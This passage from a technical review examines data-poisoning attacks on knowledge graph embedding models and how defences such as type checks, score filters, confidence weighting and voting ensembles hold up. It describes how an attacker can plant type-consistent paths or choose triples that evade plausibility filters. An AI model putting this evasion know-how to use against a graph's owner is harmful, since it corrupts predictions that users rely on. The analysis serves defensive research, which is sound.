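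Fixing the random seed would not solve the problem. Méroué and colleagues varied the starting vectors, the order of the triples, the negative triples and dropout (switching off random parts of the model during training) one at a time, and each change alone made the predictions diverge. An attacker who adds or deletes a triple changes the list that the program shuffles, so the same seed will usually produce a different order. Even with every seed fixed, training on different graphics processors led to differences as large as those between seeds. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained their models on a shared cluster with three types of processor, so some of their clean and poisoned models may have differed for this reason alone.

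Noise explains only part of the drop to 0.66. If the targets Betz and colleagues used are comparable to the original ones, retraining explains about 0.15 of the original 0.35 drop for ComplEx, and the filter problem they found explains most of the rest.

Li and colleagues' choice of targets supports this division. To reduce randomness, they use only triples that all four of their models rank first. In the imaginary test, requiring four separate runs to agree would leave the 15 secure questions and about one of the uncertain ones, and a fifth run would then get 96% of them right instead of 80%. Yet in their experiments, random deletions still leave DistMult with an MRR of 0.66 on FB15k-237, the same as in 2021. If the stricter selection did remove most of the insecure targets, something other than noise must be causing the drop, most likely the old filter.

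### Reading the results as an excess

A fair reading of an attack result subtracts the change that would have happened anyway. Subtracting the change seen after retraining on the unedited graph gives the total damage the edits cause, which is what the graph's owner cares about. Subtracting the change caused by random edits instead shows how much the attacker gains by choosing edits well, which is a better test of the attack method.

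For ConvE on WN18RR, Betz and colleagues measured an MRR of 0.998 after retraining on the unchanged graph and 0.901 after random deletions beside the targets. This drop of about 0.10 shows that even an attacker who chooses deletions at random can do damage on a sparse graph. On FB15k-237 the corresponding figures are 0.821 and 0.818, so random deletions had almost no effect there.

The largest reductions that Bhardwaj and colleagues report for deletions are both for ConvE, at 83% on WN18RR and 47% on FB15k-237. Recomputed as an excess over random deletions, they look like this:

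| ConvE, one deletion per target | WN18RR | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported fall in MRR | 83% | 47% |
| MRR after random deletions | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MRR after the best chosen deletions | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Excess over random | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Excess with the corrected filter (Betz and colleagues) | 0.73 | 0.04 |

The effect remains large on WN18RR, where MRR is 79% lower after the chosen deletions than after random ones, or 81% lower with the corrected filter. On FB15k-237, measuring against random deletions shrinks the drop from 47% to 15%, and to 5% with the corrected filter.

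An excess of 0.04 from a single run could easily be chance. A hundred targets give 200 ranks, and on FB15k-237 the reciprocal ranks after random deletions have a standard deviation of roughly 0.4. An average over 200 of them therefore has a standard error of about 0.03, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.04. This treats the ranks as independent, which they are not, but it gives the right order of magnitude. Betz and colleagues averaged five runs, and their deliberate deletions did more damage than random ones for all three models, so the effect on FB15k-237 is probably real but small. Picking the best of several methods after seeing the results also inflates the excess. If seven methods were equally good and had independent errors of about 0.03, the best-scoring one would appear about 0.04 better than the average by chance.

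Memariani and colleagues avoid some of these problems with paired tests that compare, seed by seed, the drops under random and score-based alterations. The same design with several edits per target would fill the main gap in the evidence. It should also give clearer results than the single-edit studies, because the damage from an effective attack grows with the number of edits while the noise from retraining stays about the same.

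## What protects a model against poisoned triples?

A graph's owner can screen triples before training, give doubtful ones less weight during training, or combine several models afterwards. Researchers designed most of these methods for accidental errors and tested them by adding false triples at random. In *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo (2024) classify nearly all the methods they survey under non-adversarial robustness, and note that work on deliberate manipulation has mostly produced attacks.

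Hardly any of these defences has been tested against an attacker who knew about it. One exception is the extraction filter in the Scorpius experiments. The attacker could consult this filter, which held the attack back only when it was strict enough to remove many genuine links too.

### Checking types, rules and sources

The simplest check compares the entities in each new triple with the types that its relation normally connects. It would reject many of CRIAGE's absurd additions. It should also catch many of Memariani and colleagues' random alterations, which they describe as "semantically mismatched". They keep their budgets small to avoid detection, but that doesn't help against a check that examines every triple.

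Sharma and colleagues designed the attack in *MaSS* to satisfy type constraints. Suppose the attacker wants a model to falsely predict that Ana is a citizen of France. The attacker first uses a path-ranking algorithm to find chains of relations that can stand in for "is a citizen of", such as "was born in" followed by "is located in". The attacker then fills in the middle entity, considering only entities whose type fits both relations. Finally, a gradient-based search picks the path that raises the false triple's score the most. The attacker cannot see the victim's gradients, so this search presumably runs on a substitute model.

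If the search picks Paris, the graph probably already contains (Paris, is located in, France), and the attacker only has to add (Ana, was born in, Paris). A type check would accept this triple. A rule that nobody has two birthplaces would catch it only if the graph already recorded Ana's real birthplace, and Freebase lacked a birthplace for most people.

In *MaSS*, Sharma and colleagues report that the attack had a high success rate on FB15k-237 against a range of KGE models and against DeepPath, a program that reasons by following paths through the graph. The attack is designed to leave other predictions intact, so an owner who monitors only overall accuracy is unlikely to notice it.

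Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect a narrowly targeted attack. If an attack on FB15k-237 pushed one target from first place to last in both its rankings, the MRR over all 40,932 test queries would fall by about 2/40,932, or 0.00005. Ordinary retraining changes DistMult's MRR by far more, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

Checking sources takes more work. *Does William Shakespeare REALLY Write Hamlet?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports that human judges assessed selected facts in YAGO2, and that Wikidata had software that let contributors approve or reject statements. Checking a random 1% of a large graph gives a good estimate of its error rate, but only a 1% chance of finding a single planted triple. An owner could instead require two independent sources for every fact. The Scorpius attacker would then have to publish two abstracts instead of one, but the graph would lose every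 genuine discovery that only one paper reports.

### Using the model's own scores as a filter

An owner can also train a model and remove the triples that it finds least plausible. Sharma and colleagues describe a version of this that uses reinforcement learning to decide which triples to keep. For a set $S$ of kept triples out of $N$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} f(x) + \alpha\,\frac{|S|}{N}$$

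where $f$ is a plausibility score from one or more KGE models. The second term discourages the filter from removing too much. If the scores stay fixed, removing a triple increases the reward when its score is below the average score of the kept triples by more than about $\alpha|S|/N$. The filter is therefore rewarded for applying a cutoff, and an attacker needs only to choose triples that score above it.

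The symmetry attack on the toy graph shows how easy this can be. With the clean DistMult vectors, the planted triple (Cara, $r$, Ana) outscores most of the true ones:

| Triple in the training graph | Origin | Score | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Cara, $q$, Ben) | true | 5 | 0.99 |
| (Cara, $r$, Ana) | planted | 3 | 0.95 |
| (Ana, $q$, Dan) | true | 2 | 0.88 |
| (Ana, $q$, Eve) | true | 2 | 0.88 |
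| (Eve, $q$, Ben) | true | 1 | 0.73 |

A score-based filter would remove three true triples before it reached the planted one. It would also remove true triples before it reached those that Bhardwaj and colleagues planted against DistMult to support next-ranked decoys, because each planted triple scores as high as its decoy.

Raw scores also vary between relations, so a single cutoff treats some relations more harshly than others. *Mind The Margins* (2026) avoids this by comparing each triple with other answers to the same query. The margin is the triple's score minus the score that 99% of the unrecorded answers fall below. On FB15k-237, a triple with a positive margin therefore has no more than about 145 unrecorded answers above it. A cutoff based on the margin would be fairer, but the paper warns against treating the margin as a sign of truth, because it measures only how highly the model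 scores a triple compared with other answers.

The 2023 paper that introduced the attack on multi-step questions tested a filter of this kind against deliberately chosen edits. The filter removed the 10% or 30% of facts that fitted worst with their neighbours. For questions about software vulnerabilities, going from 10% to 30% reduced the attack's Hits@5 by 0.23. It also reduced Hits@5 on ordinary questions of the same kind by 0.21, from 0.93 to 0.72, so the stricter filter hurt legitimate users almost as much as the attacker. The attacker had not adapted to the filter.

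### Why deletions need a history

All of these checks examine triples that are in the graph, so none can detect a deletion. After Bhardwaj and colleagues delete a single triple, for example, the remaining triples are all true.

Rules can't always restore missing triples. If a relation $r$ is symmetric, the owner can add the reverse of every recorded triple. But the target (Ana, $r$, Ben) is not in the training graph, so once the attacker deletes (Ben, $r$, Ana), the rule can't restore either triple. The same rule would make the planted (Cara, $r$, Ana) more harmful, because it would add the decoy (Ana, $r$, Cara) to the graph.

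An owner who keeps old versions of the graph can compare them and list every triple that has disappeared. An altered triple would appear as one removal and one addition. This helps only if the saved version predates the attack and someone reviews the changes, which is hard in a graph with thousands of legitimate edits a day.

A full comparison lists every edit, however far from the target, so it also exposes the indirect attacks of Zhang and colleagues, which checks on the target's own facts miss. These attacks need more edits, which gives a reviewer more chances to spot one.

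### Giving doubtful triples less weight

Instead of removing suspicious triples, the owner can reduce their influence on training. Xie and colleagues do this for TransE in a method called CKRL. They give each triple a confidence $C$ and multiply its loss by it:

$$C(s,r,o)\,\big[\gamma + d(s,r,o) - d(s',r,o')\big]_+$$

In the simplest version, every triple starts with a confidence of 1. Each time it fails to beat a negative triple by the margin $\gamma$, its confidence is multiplied by 0.9. Each time it succeeds, its confidence rises by 0.0001, up to a maximum of 1.

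These settings punish failure heavily. If a triple fails in a share $p$ of its comparisons, its gains and losses balance when $0.1\,p\,C = 0.0001\,(1-p)$, which gives

$$C = 0.001\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

A triple that fails only 1% of the time would eventually settle at a confidence of about 0.1. True facts that are hard for the model to fit could therefore lose most of their influence along with false ones.

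Xie and colleagues tested the method on FB15k with added false triples. Each false triple replaced one entity with another that already occurred in the same position with the same relation, so "Jane Austen wrote *Hamlet*" was possible but "Soccer wrote *Hamlet*" was not. This is a harder test than completely random noise, but nobody chose the triples for the damage they would do. The table shows filtered Hits@10:

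| False triples, relative to true ones | TransE | TransE with confidence weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | – |
| 10% | 59.8% | 61.8% |
| 20% | 56.3% | 59.5% |
| 40% | 51.8% | 56.9% |

Xie and colleagues note that the weights help more when there is more noise, but the share of lost accuracy they recover stays at about 40% at every noise level. The full version of the method, which also uses paths through the graph, can detect false triples too. When it had found a tenth of them, between 84% and 94% of the triples it had flagged were false, but the other nine-tenths of the false triples were still undetected.

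A targeted attacker may be able to plant a triple that keeps a high confidence. The confidence depends on how well the model fits the triple, and a model can easily fit a false fact about an entity that has few other facts in the graph. Poisoning already does the most damage in these sparse parts of a graph, so the confidence weights may help least there.

An attacker could also exploit the path-based version. It gives a triple more confidence if chains of up to two relations also connect its subject and object, and sets this part of the confidence to zero if there are none. Planting a *MaSS*-style path alongside a false triple could therefore raise the false triple's confidence. Xie and colleagues did not test this, and the *MaSS* attack came out six years after their method.

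### What an attacker gains from knowing the weights

The factor $1-\varphi$ in the CRIAGE formula shows why a more robust loss should help: under a logistic loss, the least plausible triples pull hardest on the vectors. If training also multiplied each triple's loss by its plausibility $\varphi$, treating that weight as fixed during each step, the strength of the pull would become

$$\varphi\,(1-\varphi)$$

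For a planted triple that scores −4, this reduces the strength from 0.98 to 0.02. An attacker who knew the formula would instead choose triples that score close to 0. These have a plausibility of 0.5 and keep a strength of 0.25, the highest possible.

The soft-truth version of the symmetry attack already adds such triples to attack DistMult. The weights would halve the initial influence of a triple at 0.5, but they would also reduce the influence of true facts that the model scores as implausible.

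Other training methods in the survey by Sharma and colleagues learn to detect noise. NoiGAN trains one network to produce false triples and another to tell them from true ones, then uses the second network's output as a confidence score. It creates its training examples by replacing entities in true triples, so it may not recognise triples that an attacker chose for a different purpose.

Adversarial training usually means training a model on inputs that someone has altered to mislead it. One method in the survey, MMKRL, combines the graph with text and images and disturbs the vectors during training. This can make predictions less sensitive to small changes in the vectors, but a planted triple keeps pulling them in the same direction throughout training. The 2023 study of attacks on multi-step questions tested a form of adversarial training that added misleading questions to the training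 data. It gave some protection when the attacker also manipulated the questions, but none when the attacker only planted facts.

### Votes from separate parts of the graph

An ensemble can give a guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Suppose an owner divides the training triples into nine disjoint parts and trains one model on each. For the query (Ana, $r$, ?), seven models rank Ben first and two rank Cara first, so the ensemble answers "Ben".

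An added or deleted triple affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. One edit can reduce Ben's lead to 6 to 3 and two edits can reduce it to 5 to 4, but reversing the majority takes at least three. In general, if the winner has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, the winner stays ahead after $m$ edits as long as

$$v_1 - m > v_2 + m$$

The attacker can choose any triples, including plausible ones and ones far from the target, and deletions count the same as additions. Altering a triple may affect two parts, because the original and its replacement can belong to different parts. Two alterations could therefore affect four parts and turn the 7 to 2 vote into 3 to 6.

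The guarantee requires the owner to assign each triple to a part by a fixed rule that uses only the triple itself, such as a hash of its text. If the assignment depended on the rest of the graph, one edit could move many triples. The guarantee also requires training to be exactly reproducible, so that an unchanged part always produces the same vote. The results of Méroué and colleagues suggest that this would be difficult, because even changing the graphics processor alters a KGE model's predictions.

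Splitting the training triples into parts could severely reduce accuracy. With nine parts, the average entity in FB15k-237 would have about four training triples in each, making each part roughly as sparse as the whole of WN18RR. In WN18RR, the average entity would have less than half a triple per part. If an entity has four facts, the chance that a given part contains none of them is $(8/9)^4$, or 62%. A model trained on that part has learned nothing about the entity from true facts, so its vote is little better than a guess.

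Many correct predictions on WN18RR also depend on a reversed triple, which ends up in only one of the nine parts, so the other eight models have to predict the answer without it. The ensemble might therefore guarantee few correct answers on WN18RR, the graph that is easiest to poison.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) measures this drawback for models that label the nodes of a graph. With more than about 30 separate sets of edges, the ensemble was less accurate than a simple network that ignores edges. With too few parts, the vote gave hardly any usable guarantee against even one poisoned label or edge. The paper uses link prediction to add edges to the sparse parts, which allows many more parts. This is hard to do for a KGE model, because link prediction is the task that needs protecting, and a model such as DistMult has no information about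 an entity beyond its triples.

Sharma and colleagues describe an ensemble for knowledge graphs by Wan and colleagues, who train small models on subgraphs gathered by random walks and combine their scores in a weighted sum. The ensemble was much more robust to injected noise than single models were, but it doesn't provide the same guarantee. The subgraphs can overlap, so one planted triple can affect several models. One extreme score can also outweigh the others in a sum. If eight models each score Ben one point above Cara and a poisoned ninth scores Cara ten points above Ben, an equally weighted sum ranks Cara first, while a vote ranks Ben first by 8 to 1.

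A guarantee can also cover movements of vectors instead of edits to the graph. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a query many times and calculates a lower bound $p$ on how often the model still returns the correct entity. If $p$ is above one half, the answer is certified against any shift of the query shorter than

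$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$, this radius is 0.13.

This formula doesn't give the number of poisoned triples a model can withstand. Retraining moves the vectors of the candidate answers as well as those in the query, and the formula doesn't limit how far one edit can move them. In the earlier symmetry example, a single training step on one planted triple moved Ana's vector by 0.71 and Cara's by 1.12.
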